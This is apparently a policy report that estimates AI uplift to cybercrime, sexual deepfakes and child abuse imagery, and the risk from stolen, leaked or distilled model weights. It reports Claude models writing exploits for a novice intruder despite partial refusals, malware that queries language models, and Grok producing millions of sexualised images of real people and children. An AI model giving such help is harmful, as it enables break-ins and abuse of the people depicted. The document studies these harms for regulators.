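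His costs were low because he was using Claude installations he had stolen. The results are harder to judge. Claude estimated what the stolen data was worth, and the two models refused most often at this stage, when the purpose was most obvious. He eventually got some suggestions. Nothing in the records shows that he earned any money, but his victims still had to deal with the break-ins.

Here the model supplied skill as well as labour. The man could give only vague instructions, so he would have got much less from a model that needed guidance. Uren thinks the man could now do the same with something like Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model from Alibaba that runs locally. That seems premature, because models small enough for a home computer trail the frontier by six to twelve months or more in general ability, and one of the two models the man used, Opus 4.5, led the field as recently as November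 2025. A large open-weight model on a rented service is a more convincing substitute, because one such model, GLM-5.2, got about as far as Opus 4.5 in AISI's simulated attacks.

Ready-made tools would have helped him exploit weaknesses for which others had already written attacks. The Cambridge researchers found that beginners on criminal forums did better with such scripts than with AI. But he broke into companies of different kinds, using attacks that Claude wrote for each one, and he probably could not have done that with scripts, however much time he had.

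One man's success is weak evidence of how often beginners succeed, because nobody knows how many tried and gave up. The logs researchers get also come from people careless enough to lose them. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports on a larger set of logs that Cisco's Talos group found exposed online. Hackers of all skill levels had used mostly closed models to write attack software and look for flaws. The set included logs from Claude Code, Codex and Gemini, which people normally run with their makers' closed models, so it would tend to leave out criminals who prefer open ones.

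### Malware that calls a model

In 2025, Russian state hackers used malicious software called PROMPTSTEAL against Ukrainian targets. It drew attention because it contacted a language model while running on the victim's computer. The model was the 32-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder, which anyone could download. The hackers used a copy hosted by Hugging Face to write short commands for collecting information and documents.

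This is the weakest case for uplift. The hackers could have written such simple commands in advance, as the makers of such software have done for decades, and a much smaller model could have produced them. Each request would have cost a fraction of a cent, while prewritten commands cost nothing. The one plausible advantage of using a model is that the commands can vary from one victim to the next, which might make the software harder to recognise. But the software stops working if the host cuts off access to the model.

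Google Threat Intelligence Group has since described PROMPTSPY, Android malware that sent requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smallest hosted models. Google says it disabled the assets connected with the malware. Both programs show regulators that a small model is enough for this use and that the company hosting it can interrupt the attack.

### A flaw that AI probably found

In May 2026 Google reported that well-known criminal groups had been planning to attack many organisations at once through a flaw in a popular open-source tool for managing computer systems. The tool's maker did not know about the flaw, which let someone with a valid password skip the second login check. Google told the maker and thinks it may have stopped the attack before it began, so there is no loss to count. The cost of the work is unknown.

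Google has "high confidence" that an AI model helped find the flaw and write the program that exploited it. It cites the program's long explanatory notes, textbook layout and invented severity rating. These are good evidence that a model wrote the program, but much weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, since a person could have found it and then asked a model for the code. As evidence that a model helped with the discovery, Google notes that the developer had built in an exception that contradicted the purpose of the login check, and that language models are better than older automated tools at noticing such contradictions.

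Older tools would therefore probably have missed the flaw. A skilled person with time could have found it, because the flawed tool's code is public. It is uncertain whether a mid-sized model could have found it. Google doesn't think the criminals used Gemini and has not named the model. But reading code for a mistake in logic is closer to AISI's short exercises than to a long attack. DeepSeek V4 Pro, released shortly before Google's report, was only about five months behind the frontier on those exercises.

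The Cambridge researchers found no credible account of a forum member discovering a new flaw with AI. The case doesn't contradict that finding, because the groups that Google caught had little reason to discuss their plan in public.

### From evidence to expected losses

None of these cases tells a regulator how much crime a model will cause in a year. SaferAI, a French non-profit organisation that works on AI risk management, has built a method for estimating it. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, describe nine kinds of attack and treat the yearly loss from each as the product of four numbers:

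expected yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Researchers first estimate the four numbers for attackers who use little or no AI, using threat intelligence, past cases and expert review. Experts then estimate how each number would change if the attackers had a model with a given score on two hacking benchmarks. A computer repeatedly picks a random value for each number from the experts' ranges and multiplies the four values. The result is a spread of possible losses, which shows how uncertain the estimate is.

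In one of the nine scenarios, attackers at the third of five levels of ability, roughly an organised gang, use ransomware to lock victims' files and demand payment. The figures here are invented to show the arithmetic. Suppose that 100 gangs each make 20 attempts a year, 5 percent of attempts succeed, and each success does $1 million of damage. The expected loss is $100 million a year. If AI raises these numbers to 120 gangs, 25 attempts, 6 percent and $1.1 million, each rises by a quarter or less, but the expected loss nearly doubles to $198 million because the four increases multiply.

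If each of the four new numbers could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, and the errors are independent, the total could be wrong by a factor of about four. The loss with AI could then be between about $50 million and $790 million, a range that includes the $100 million from before. If the same mistake affected all four estimates, the range would be wider.

Murray and colleagues found that the AI of 2025 raised the expected loss in seven of the nine scenarios. All four factors contributed, and none dominated. They rightly advise against using the exact figures for decisions. Nine human experts estimated only one scenario, in two rounds with a discussion in between. For the others, language models stood in for the experts, and one human reviewed the models' answers. The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about chances of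 success. The models generally estimated less uplift, with less uncertainty.

The baseline in this method is crime with almost no AI, so its results overstate what any single new model adds. The method can be adapted because the four numbers depend on benchmark scores. An assessor could run it with the score of the best open-weight model, then with the score of the model under review, and take the difference as an estimate of marginal uplift in money. This would work only while the benchmarks can distinguish the two models. Once both solve every task, the estimated difference is zero even if the real one is not.

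### Does open-weight progress make restrictions pointless?

Uren's claim that governments can't keep dangerous models from criminals rests mainly on ordinary hacking, and later evidence has strengthened it. In June, Uren conceded that criminals could not simply ask an open-weight model to run a whole campaign, and he thought such models mostly sped up experts' work. Three months later, Sela described a campaign in which open-weight models did most of the work with only a few instructions per target, although a closed model helped direct them.

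Defenders of restrictions can also use Uren's concession to support their case. If open-weight models mainly help people who are already skilled, then a stronger model that makes up for missing skill could bring in many more attackers, and keeping it from them still prevents crime. The hacker with 14 victims shows what that might look like. Aaron Walton, a security analyst at Expel, told Axios that hackers are still more likely to use Claude and ChatGPT because open models take more expertise and computing power (Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier*).

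The same article describes a ransomware attack that one hacker had largely automated with AI agents. A specialist at Sysdig, the company that uncovered it, thought that someone with no ransomware skills could do the same. Walton pointed out that the AI may have made up the payment address, and that the victim's files could not be recovered. An expert would have noticed both mistakes. If victims can't pay, and wouldn't get their files back if they did, the attack does a good deal of damage but makes the attacker no money.

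Other evidence complicates the division between experts and novices. Murray and colleagues did not find that AI consistently helps either weaker or stronger attackers more. The hacker with 14 victims was a novice by most measures, and the safeguards on two leading hosted models hardly slowed him. His requests resembled those of legitimate security professionals, and the OALABS researchers think broader refusals would hurt defenders more than attackers. Someone who rents an open-weight model, as the card thief did, also needs no hardware to run it and much less of the technical knowledge that Walton mentions.

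Restrictions therefore seem to do little against ordinary break-ins at poorly defended companies, where open-weight models already work well enough. They matter more for the hardest tasks, such as turning a flaw in a well-protected browser into a full takeover. Kimi K3 failed at this every time, while the best closed models succeeded about half the time. Few criminals can do this work themselves, so a model that did it for them would give most of them a new ability.

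The advantage from withholding a model may last longer than open models take to catch up. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), an economic analysis of decisions to withhold model weights, distinguishes the lag between releases from the time attackers take to switch models and from the attacks they then carry out. AISI's figure of four to seven months measures only the lag. Withholding a model might gain defenders much more time than that against a gang that is content with its old methods. But it would gain them almost no time beyond the lag against the card thief, who switched from GLM-5.2 to DeepSeek V4 Pro in the middle of a campaign.

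## Measuring what models add to harassment and sexual abuse imagery

Fake sexual images of classmates, former partners, celebrities and children come from image models, which turn a description or a photograph into a new picture. These models are much smaller than the language models behind chatbots, and a good one runs on an ordinary gaming computer. Free image models released years ago are good enough to do this harm, so a regulator who monitors only the most advanced models will miss it.

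Stolen money doesn't measure the harm of sexual deepfakes. Some people make them for profit, but Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, also list curiosity, revenge and the wish to demean or silence someone. Victims, most of them women, suffer humiliation, harassment and stalking, often because the person who posts the image adds details that identify them. More useful measures are how many images people make, whom the images depict and how easily a newcomer can start making them.

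### From photo editing to an upload

People faked nude photographs long before AI, first in the darkroom and later with editing software, but few could do it convincingly. Early face-swap programs also took a lot of technical skill. According to *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026), a small number of makers therefore produced most of the material and mainly targeted female celebrities.

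Apps removed most of that difficulty. One undressing app of the 2010s had more than 95,000 active users, according to *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), which maps the technologies behind such images. Current versions let anyone upload a photograph, such as a school portrait, and get a fake nude within minutes.

Models mostly save labour in fraud, but in harassment and sexual abuse imagery they give offenders a skill that most of them never had. The uplift is therefore very large compared with manual editing. It is much smaller compared with the apps and free models offenders can already get, unless a new model is easier to access or makes something new, such as video.

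Skill still matters to some offenders. The Internet Watch Foundation's (IWF) *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* reports that many makers of realistic abuse images use powerful hardware and methods that can take months to master. The IWF is a British charity that finds child sexual abuse images online and gets them removed.

### Counting images and victims

The Internet Watch Foundation's counts are among the most careful because trained analysts check the material against the law. They confirmed 8,029 realistic AI-made images and videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, 14 percent more than in 2024, according to *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). The growth rate is very different when measured in other units.

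| What the IWF counted | 2024 | 2025 | January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI images and videos | About 7,000 | 8,029 | – |
| AI videos only | 13 | 3,443 | – |
| AI still images only | About 7,000 | 4,586 | – |
| Reports containing realistic AI imagery | 193 | 491 | – |
| Children's reports of suspected fakes of themselves | – | 397 | 420 |
| Those reports that analysts confirmed as illegal | – | 221 | 268 |

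The 2024 total and both still-image figures are calculated from the charity's other numbers. Still images fell by about a third, while videos rose from almost none to more than 3,000. Better video models probably explain much of this change, although the charity counts only what its analysts find. Reports rose by 154 percent, according to The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026). A single report can lead to one image or to many, so the two growth rates can differ without either being wrong.

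Realistic AI imagery still appears in a tiny share of confirmed reports. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Annual Report 2025* gives 311,610 confirmed reports of all kinds, more than 600 for each one with realistic AI imagery. The true share is probably higher, because analysts can mistake the best fakes for photographs. The AI videos were also more extreme, with 65 percent in the most severe category in British law, compared with 43 percent of other criminal videos.

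The last two rows of the table are closer to a count of victims. They come from a British helpline for under-18s who find sexual images of themselves online or fear that someone will share them. *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026) reports that more children complained of fakes in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. Part of the rise may reflect growing awareness, because the helpline only began asking about fakes in 2025. Analysts confirm that an image is illegal, but they rely on the child's word that it is fake. In October the IWF reported that it had found more AI-made abuse images in six months than in the whole previous year, so the fall in still images seems to have ended.

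Surveys reach people who never contact a helpline, but most ask whether people have seen or heard of deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio of people. *Behind the Deepfake* (Sippy, Enock and colleagues, 2024) reports that about 15 percent of 1,403 British adults surveyed that year had seen harmful deepfakes. Other surveys found that 15 percent of American high school students had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone connected with their school, and that 13 percent of British teenagers had some experience of a sexual deepfake. All 1,000 students in a school could report the same incident in a survey, so these percentages are far higher than the share of teenagers depicted in one.

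### Models made to depict one person

The two teenage surveys appear in *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), an Oxford Internet Institute study of where the images come from. Anyone with a downloaded image model can train it further on pictures of one person, and the resulting variant will produce new pictures of that person. The training takes about 15 minutes on a consumer-grade computer.

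Hawkins and colleagues found almost 35,000 such variants on public model-sharing sites, with almost 15 million downloads since November 2022. The people depicted ranged from global celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers. Of the 2,000 variants the researchers examined more closely, 96 percent depicted women. Many carried labels that suggested sexual use, but the researchers generated no images, so they could not say how many people used the variants that way. The download total also doesn't reliably indicate how many images were made, because one variant can produce any number of them.

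The sites' rules already banned sexual images of real people. The site that hosted most of the variants later promised to remove them all, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators*. Removal makes the variants harder for newcomers to find, but people who have already downloaded copies still have them.

To study how people use such models, Cui and colleagues collected 41 days of posts, from late January to early March 2026, from a section of an anonymous forum where members ask others to make sexual images. They found 24,105 fake images and videos, about a third of them videos. Models that anyone can download dominated production. One open model accounted for about two-thirds of the videos, and one family of open models for more than 40 percent of the images.

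People who were not celebrities accounted for 55.8 percent of the targets, compared with 4.7 percent in earlier studies. The rise is partly an artefact of the best-known earlier site allowing only celebrities as targets. The software that sorted celebrities from others was also right on only 88 of 100 test images. Even so, requests for images of ordinary people outnumbered those for celebrities nearly three to one, which is strong evidence that forum members now ask for images of people they know.

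A small group of makers supplied most of the material, and the busiest produced 780 items. People who request images from them need neither skill nor a computer that can run the model. Kapoor and colleagues judged in 2024 that open image models carried considerable marginal risk, and the activity on this forum supports that judgement. But it suggests that one more downloadable model would change little, since the makers already have what they need.

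### When the tool was already on the page

Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, built into the social network X. In December 2025 xAI added image editing, which let users publicly ask Grok to alter posted photographs. On 31 December Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini, and requests surged.

New York Times journalists Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, counted more than 4.4 million Grok images in the nine days to 8 January, up from 311,762 in the previous nine. They estimated that at least 1.8 million were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about three million sexualised images over 11 days, including 23,000 of children.

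The larger estimate covers two more days and includes men and children. It comes from a random sample of 20,000 images, 101 of which were sexualised images of children, so sampling error alone means the total number of such images could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. The group did not look at what users had asked for, so its total mixes altered photographs of real people with pictures of invented ones, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

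By comparison, MrDeepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual videos, held 43,000 of them at its peak in 2023. Grok produced about 40 times that number of images in nine days, though a picture of someone in a bikini is not equivalent to an explicit video.

Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, explain the difference by counting steps. An offender using a separate tool must find the tool, obtain a photograph, make the image in private and publish it. On X, one public reply to a photograph did all four, and the result appeared in the same conversation. Many people who posted such replies would probably never have looked for an undressing app.

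Grok's uplift came from offering the tool free to an enormous audience. Publicity mattered too, because use was far lower before Musk's posts. Offenders could already make pictures like these with downloadable models, so an assessor who compared only image quality would have put the uplift near zero.

X limited image generation to paying users on 8 January, which sharply cut the number of images. About a week later, it said that Grok's account would no longer put real people in revealing clothing. Fontana and colleagues then measured how often Grok still made sexualised images of real people between 19 February and 27 March. They collected about two million public conversations with Grok and examined 50,041 in which it had made an image. In 1,526 of these, about 3 percent, Grok had supplied a sexualised image of a real person at a user's request.

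Differences in method can't fully explain the drop from at least 41 percent to 3 percent, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. The Times counted sexualised images of women whether or not a user had asked for one, while Fontana and colleagues required an explicit request. Fontana and colleagues also had to leave out 1,436 conversations whose images were no longer available, some of which may have disappeared because X or the users removed abusive material. If all of these conversations had been abusive, the share would have been just under 6 percent.

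Repeat users caused most of the remaining cases. The 1,526 cases came from 839 accounts, of which 170 were responsible for 56 percent of the cases and nine for a fifth. A provider that can see its users could have closed those nine accounts, although their owners might have opened new ones.

These figures cover only what happened in public. In January the new limits did not apply to Grok's own app and website, where people could still make sexual images in private. The IWF found that people had used the app to make sexual images of children aged 11 to 13, according to Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses*. Outsiders also have trouble checking X. Marsh argues in *Sexualized images on X* that the problem there goes well beyond Grok, and says X blocked research by the campaign group AlgorithmWatch.

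### What a one-dollar picture shows

Hughes and colleagues suggest monitoring safeguards more cheaply by tracking what people pay to get around them. They quote a 2023 forum advertisement for fake nude pictures at $1 each, $8 for 10, $40 for 50 and $75 for 90. If safeguards weaken, buyers can get the same pictures free from mainstream services, and the price should fall.

The idea is attractive because anyone can record prices without testing a model or making an abusive image. But better downloadable models would lower prices even if hosted services kept their safeguards intact, and a police crackdown might raise them. Some sellers on these forums also take the money and deliver nothing, so advertised prices are not always real. Price may not be the main obstacle anyway, because a buyer also has to find a seller, trust them and leave a record of the payment.

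Researchers could learn more from forum prices if they recorded the price of the same service every week, along with the number of sellers, and looked for changes around known events. For nine days during the Grok episode, for example, X gave away the kind of pictures that forum sellers charged for, so prices or sales should have dipped in early January 2026 and recovered once X restricted the feature. If they did not, forum prices probably reflect competition among sellers more than the strength of large providers' safeguards.

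### Text and voice

There is far less evidence on harassment by text. Abusers can write insults and threats without a model, so models probably help them by letting them send more messages, in more languages and with more variety. Hughes and colleagues note that generated messages vary more than copied ones, which makes them harder for filters to recognise. They consider harassment a more urgent concern than hacking, but most of their evidence for this is about images.

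Lin and colleagues found that uncensored language models readily write hateful and violent text, and that a third of the models they identified had spread to five other hosting sites. Abusers can therefore get such text, but the researchers did not count messages sent to real people. The AI Security Institute's graded test covered only fraud. Social media companies could fill some of the gap by publishing how much user-reported abuse comes from automated accounts.

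The best-documented sexual harm involving text comes from chatbots that play child characters. In 2025 IWF analysts found companion sites that offered explicit conversations with simulated children and could make illegal images alongside the chat. Members of the public had reached these sites through advertisements on mainstream social media.

There is even less evidence on voice. Forum members often discuss using cloned voices for romance scams and disagree about how well they work, but Hughes and colleagues report no cases of cloned voices being used for harassment. The IWF describes AI-made abuse material with sound as an emerging concern. It doesn't normally assess reports that contain only audio, so the absence of voice material from its totals is weak evidence of how much exists.

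### Laws against the act and the product

Laws can target the person who makes an image, the person who shares it or the company that supplies the tool. In the United States, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025 made it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, whether real or AI-made. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. This could matter a good deal to victims, because in an earlier experiment that Fontana and colleagues cite, X removed none of the non-consensual sexual images reported to it within three weeks, but quickly removed similar content after copyright complaints. The Act does not ban making an image in private or supplying the tool.

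Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 banned sharing fake intimate images of people without their consent, but critics objected that making them was still legal. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it an offence to create or request such an image of an adult without consent. That law could apply to someone who uses a downloaded model at home, but the police are unlikely to learn of an image that nobody shares.

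In December 2025 the British government announced plans to ban nudification apps, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes. The IWF has welcomed a move to let approved organisations test whether AI models can make child abuse images. Without special permission, testers who succeeded would be breaking the law.

An amendment to the European Union's AI Act bans nudification apps and AI systems that make child sexual abuse material, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, too recently for any evidence of its effect. It lets regulators act directly against a company that sells an undressing app or builds the function into a larger service. It does little about an individual who runs a downloaded model, because the AI Act generally puts no duties on people who use AI for purely personal purposes. Member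 states' criminal laws have to cover that person, and in March 2026 EU legislators were still negotiating common rules on AI-made child abuse images, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *Charity urges for ‘zero tolerance’ of ‘dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse* (2026).

Regulators can also act quickly against a hosted service without a new law. According to The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days*, Indonesia and Malaysia were the first countries to block Grok. The European Commission opened an investigation into X under its existing rules for online platforms.

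Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro provide the best evidence on whether such laws reduce the number of images. The US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act on 28 April 2025, and within a week MrDeepfakes closed after a service provider cut it off. The researchers tracked three other sites from November 2024 to September 2025 and used activity in each site's other pornography sections to estimate how much fake material its users would have posted without these events. Posting of fake material on all three sites ended up at or above that estimate, and the researchers found no sign that anyone was taking images down.

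This is good evidence that a new law and the closure of one site did not drive users away. It is weaker evidence that total activity stayed the same, because the study did not subtract the activity lost when MrDeepfakes closed, and activity on one of the three sites had started rising before the vote. The study also ended eight months before the duty to remove images took effect.

Some users may also misunderstand the law. *It Takes a Forum* (2026), a study of the communities that make these images, quotes a forum member who believed in August 2025 that fake pornography of celebrities was still legal in Britain. Sharing it without consent was already a crime there.

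*It Takes a Forum* recommends stricter rules for the businesses that forums depend on, such as payment companies, model-sharing sites and file-sharing services. The closure of MrDeepfakes shows that one supplier can shut down a large site. But makers adapt. For example, one model-sharing site turned to cryptocurrency after mainstream payment companies withdrew. Rules like these will probably do more to stop casual users than the small group of committed makers who already have the models on their own computers. Many casual users seem to have given up on Grok once they had to pay.

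## Estimating what a stolen or leaked model would add

A leak of weights is permanent, but its effect on crime may be brief or nil, depending on what criminals could already download when it happened and how soon an equally good model became freely available.

### The head start

A stolen model's head start is the time between its theft and the release of an equally capable open-weight model. Until that release, the thief can do things on a private computer that nobody can do with a free model, and afterwards anyone can do them.

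The measured lag between open-weight models and the frontier gives a rough forecast of when open models will match the model under review. If open models trail the frontier by g months, and the model under review is as good as the frontier was d months ago, open models should match it in about g − d months. If d is larger than g, they already have. With a lag of six months, a model as good as the frontier of two months ago would have a head start of about four months, while one as good as the frontier of eight months ago would have none.

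Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025. GLM-5.2, released the following June, got about as far in AISI's simulated attacks. For that kind of work, stealing Opus 4.5's weights on release day would have given a thief a lead of about seven months. Stealing them in March would have given a lead of about three months, and stealing them in July would have given none. A developer that keeps a model's weights secure for half a year therefore prevents most of what criminals could gain from the model's general abilities.

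The forecast depends on the task, because open models take longer to catch up on private tests than on public ones. It also depends on the thief's computer. For a criminal with one gaming graphics card, the right comparison for a stolen model is the best free model that fits on the card. A small hosted model could therefore be worth stealing for someone working at home even if a much larger free model already matched it. Renting the larger model would remove most of that advantage, but a provider could then monitor its use.

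### Three leaks from 2022 to 2024

NovelAI, a subscription service for writing stories and making anime pictures, launched its image generator in early October 2022. It said that intruders broke into its code repositories on 6 October, and copies of the image model soon spread online. NovelAI had built the model by taking Stable Diffusion, which Stability AI had published on 22 August, and retraining it on a large collection of labelled anime drawings. Anyone who wanted a general image generator could already use Stable Diffusion, so the leak gave them no head start.

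For anime pictures, the leaked model was clearly better than the free alternatives. Nobody can say how long that advantage would have lasted, because hobbyists blended the leaked weights into new models and shared them under other names. Many of the free anime models that followed were built from the leak, so they don't show when independent models would have caught up. No public case clearly ties a crime to the leaked weights, but this is weak evidence that the leak was harmless, because the model could draw explicit pictures and the IWF's main AI counts cover realistic images rather than anime.

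Meta's LLaMA leaked on 3 March 2023, a week after Meta began taking access requests from researchers. Meta said only that some people had tried to get around its approval process. According to Tech Newsday's *Meta's LLaMA leaks*, an anonymous user posted the smallest and largest versions on the message board 4chan, and someone then proposed adding the download link to Meta's page beside the official request form. About a week later, a programmer had a version running on a laptop.

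This leak gave people something new, because no freely downloadable model of similar size was as good. The smallest version, with 7 billion parameters, lost this advantage first, when the American company MosaicML released MPT-7B on 5 May and rated it as equal. The 65-billion-parameter version kept its lead until about 18 July, when Meta published the stronger Llama 2. There is little public evidence of crime committed with the leaked weights, and the best-known criminal chatbot of that summer, WormGPT, reportedly ran on a model that had been freely available since 2021.

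In late January 2024, an anonymous user posted a model called Miqu on Hugging Face. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that an employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed copy of an old Mistral model. Mistral had built that model from Llama 2, and it closely resembled Mistral Medium, the company's best hosted model at the time. About a week after the leak, Alibaba published Qwen1.5-72B, which matched Mistral Medium in Alibaba's own tests. No public case links Miqu to a crime, and the Russian "hacker AI" that Kommersant described used one of Mistral's openly published models.

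| Leaked model | Date of leak | Comparable open-weight model | Head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| NovelAI's image model | 6 October 2022 | Stable Diffusion, 22 August 2022 | None for general images; unknown for anime |
| LLaMA, 7 billion parameters | 3 March 2023 | MPT-7B, 5 May 2023 | 2 months |
| LLaMA, 65 billion parameters | 3 March 2023 | Llama 2, 18 July 2023 | 4½ months |
| Mistral's Miqu | 28 January 2024 | Qwen1.5-72B, early February 2024 | About a week |

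Miqu's head start was short partly because the model was old. Mensch said its main training had finished four months before the leak. A model stolen on the day of its release would still be months ahead, so the table doesn't show that a week is now typical.

The LLaMA and Mistral leaks both came through outsiders who had legitimate copies, so stronger security on the developers' own servers would not have prevented either leak.

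### Thefts in 2026

Headlines in 2026 used "leak" and "theft" for several incidents in which nobody took a finished model's weights. In March, a packaging error made public 500,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, according to OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026). The code could help competitors build a similar tool, but it doesn't contain the model.

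In April, outsiders gained access to Mythos, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous to release generally. AllSides' *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (2026) reports that one member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor, and that the group used information from an earlier leak to guess where the model was. The group had used Mythos continuously since its release, though not for cyberattacks. Because the group was using a running service, Anthropic could end its access and, with it, any advantage the model gave.

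The breach at Fireworks AI, a company that runs models for more than 10,000 customers, came closer to a weight theft. On 6 October the company discovered that someone had used its internal credentials without permission. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) reports that for a limited number of accounts the breach reached "secrets" (passwords and digital keys), "datasets and incomplete models". Later that month, intruders also got into the company's development machines through an outside cloud provider.

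The harm that customers have reported came from the keys and data, and none of it required a stolen model. David (2026), in *Fireworks AI Breach*, describes three cases. Uber said the attacker read driver's licence data, and Notion said the exposed data included transcripts of conversations with its AI. At Cursor, which makes coding software, stolen credentials led to a tampered add-on for programmers. Notion also used Fireworks to run open-weight models, which a thief would gain nothing by copying.

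Fireworks linked the breaches to a wider trade in stolen access to AI models. Greig's *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (2026) reports that Google's investigators have seen intruders run up more than $100,000 in charges on a victim's account in one day. Some groups specialise in breaking in and pass the access to others who resell it. For a criminal who wants a strong model, stolen access is often an easier option than stolen weights, because the victim pays for the computing and the thief needs no hardware. But a victim can cancel a stolen key, whereas stolen weights would work indefinitely. In one case in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), an attacker used a stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

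### When a free equal doesn't settle the matter

Two models can score the same on every test but differ in how useful they are to a criminal, most obviously because of their safeguards. A developer may train a model to refuse harmful requests only shortly before release, so a copy stolen earlier would lack that training. This advantage over open-weight models is usually small, because people quickly publish uncensored versions of new ones. A stolen model adds more if the open model lacks dangerous knowledge, since removing refusals doesn't restore what a model never learned. OpenAI, for example, filtered some material on chemical and biological weapons out of the training data for the open-weight models it released in 2025.

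Special training data can also set a model apart. It made NovelAI's image model much better at one kind of picture than a general image model from the same month. A mid-sized model trained on a security company's unpublished records of software flaws might be more useful to a hacker than a stronger general model. An assessor who relied on a general index would estimate the specialized model's head start as zero and miss the reason to guard it.

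A model can also contain personal data. Researchers have repeatedly got language models to recite passages from their training text, including names and contact details. If a hospital or a messaging company trains a model on its customers' records, anyone who steals the weights may be able to recover some of them. The head start doesn't matter here, because no open-weight equivalent contains those records. The harm to the people in the data also doesn't depend on how capable the model is, so even a small, outdated model may need protection.

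*Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026) reports that intruders at Fireworks reached unfinished model weights and fragments of datasets belonging to a few customers. An unfinished model is probably worth little as a general tool, but customers often use services like Fireworks to adapt a model to their own data. Any assessment of the theft should therefore start with what those customers had trained on.

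### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation means training one model, the "student", on the answers of another, the "teacher". Developers do this to make smaller and cheaper versions of their own models. An outsider can do it without permission by sending the teacher many questions through ordinary accounts and training a student on the replies. Protecting the teacher's weights doesn't prevent this, because the weights never leave the developer's servers.

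Google Threat Intelligence Group reported in February 2026 that such attempts on Gemini had increased over the previous year. In one campaign, someone sent more than 100,000 prompts designed to expose Gemini's detailed reasoning, apparently to reproduce it in languages other than English. Google detected the campaign as it happened and protected the reasoning. The attempts it saw came from private companies and researchers around the world. In 2025, it saw no direct attacks on frontier models by the state-backed and propaganda groups it tracks.

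Anthropic has described much larger campaigns. In February, its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By September, Anthropic had identified campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that operators linked to Alibaba accounted for 151 million exchanges between May and July, about 1,500 times the number of prompts in Google's example. Some laboratories also bought records of other people's conversations from resellers, so closing the laboratories' own accounts wouldn't have stopped them from getting data.

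The Alibaba campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, according to 93.5 The Lloyd, a radio station's news site. That is roughly 850 a day per account, far more than most people send, so a provider has a fair chance of noticing. But Anthropic had already observed 151 million exchanges by the end of July, so detection limits copying but doesn't prevent it.

A student usually isn't a perfect copy, because answers contain much less information than weights. It can still be useful to criminals, because whoever trains it decides whether it refuses anything. A gang is unlikely to carry out distillation on this scale, but it could download the resulting model. Several of the accused companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, publish open-weight models that rank among the best available. If Anthropic's account is right, distillation helps open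 models catch up, which shortens the head start of every closed model, including those that nobody steals.

The size of that effect is unknown. Anthropic competes with these companies and wants governments to act against them, and the number of exchanges doesn't show how much the exchanges improved the student models. The companies also have strong researchers and would have made progress anyway. I would treat distillation as one reason not to expect today's lag to last, but the evidence doesn't support subtracting a particular number of months from it.

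Training methods can leak too. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* points out that someone can pass on some of them in a brief conversation. A competitor who learns a better method can build an equally capable model without stealing any weights.

### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) provides the most widely used scale of how well a developer protects its weights. The researchers interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff. They sorted attackers into five groups by resources and defined a security level meant to stop each group. The levels are cumulative, so a developer at level 3 should also stop the two weaker groups.

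| Level | Attackers it should stop | Typical attacker's resources | What it roughly demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | Basic measures such as software updates and access controls |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 | Good industry practice throughout, with weights kept on designated servers |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experts, several months, $1 million | Few copies of the weights, few people with access, and interfaces that make copying hard |
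| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, $10 million | Much stricter isolation, hardware protection and checks on suppliers |
| SL5 | Those agencies' top-priority operations | 1,000 people, years, $1 billion | Near-complete isolation and specially designed hardware |

RAND thought in 2024 that no developer could reach SL5 without help from governments. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published in 2026, is a first attempt to turn that level into detailed requirements for data centres.

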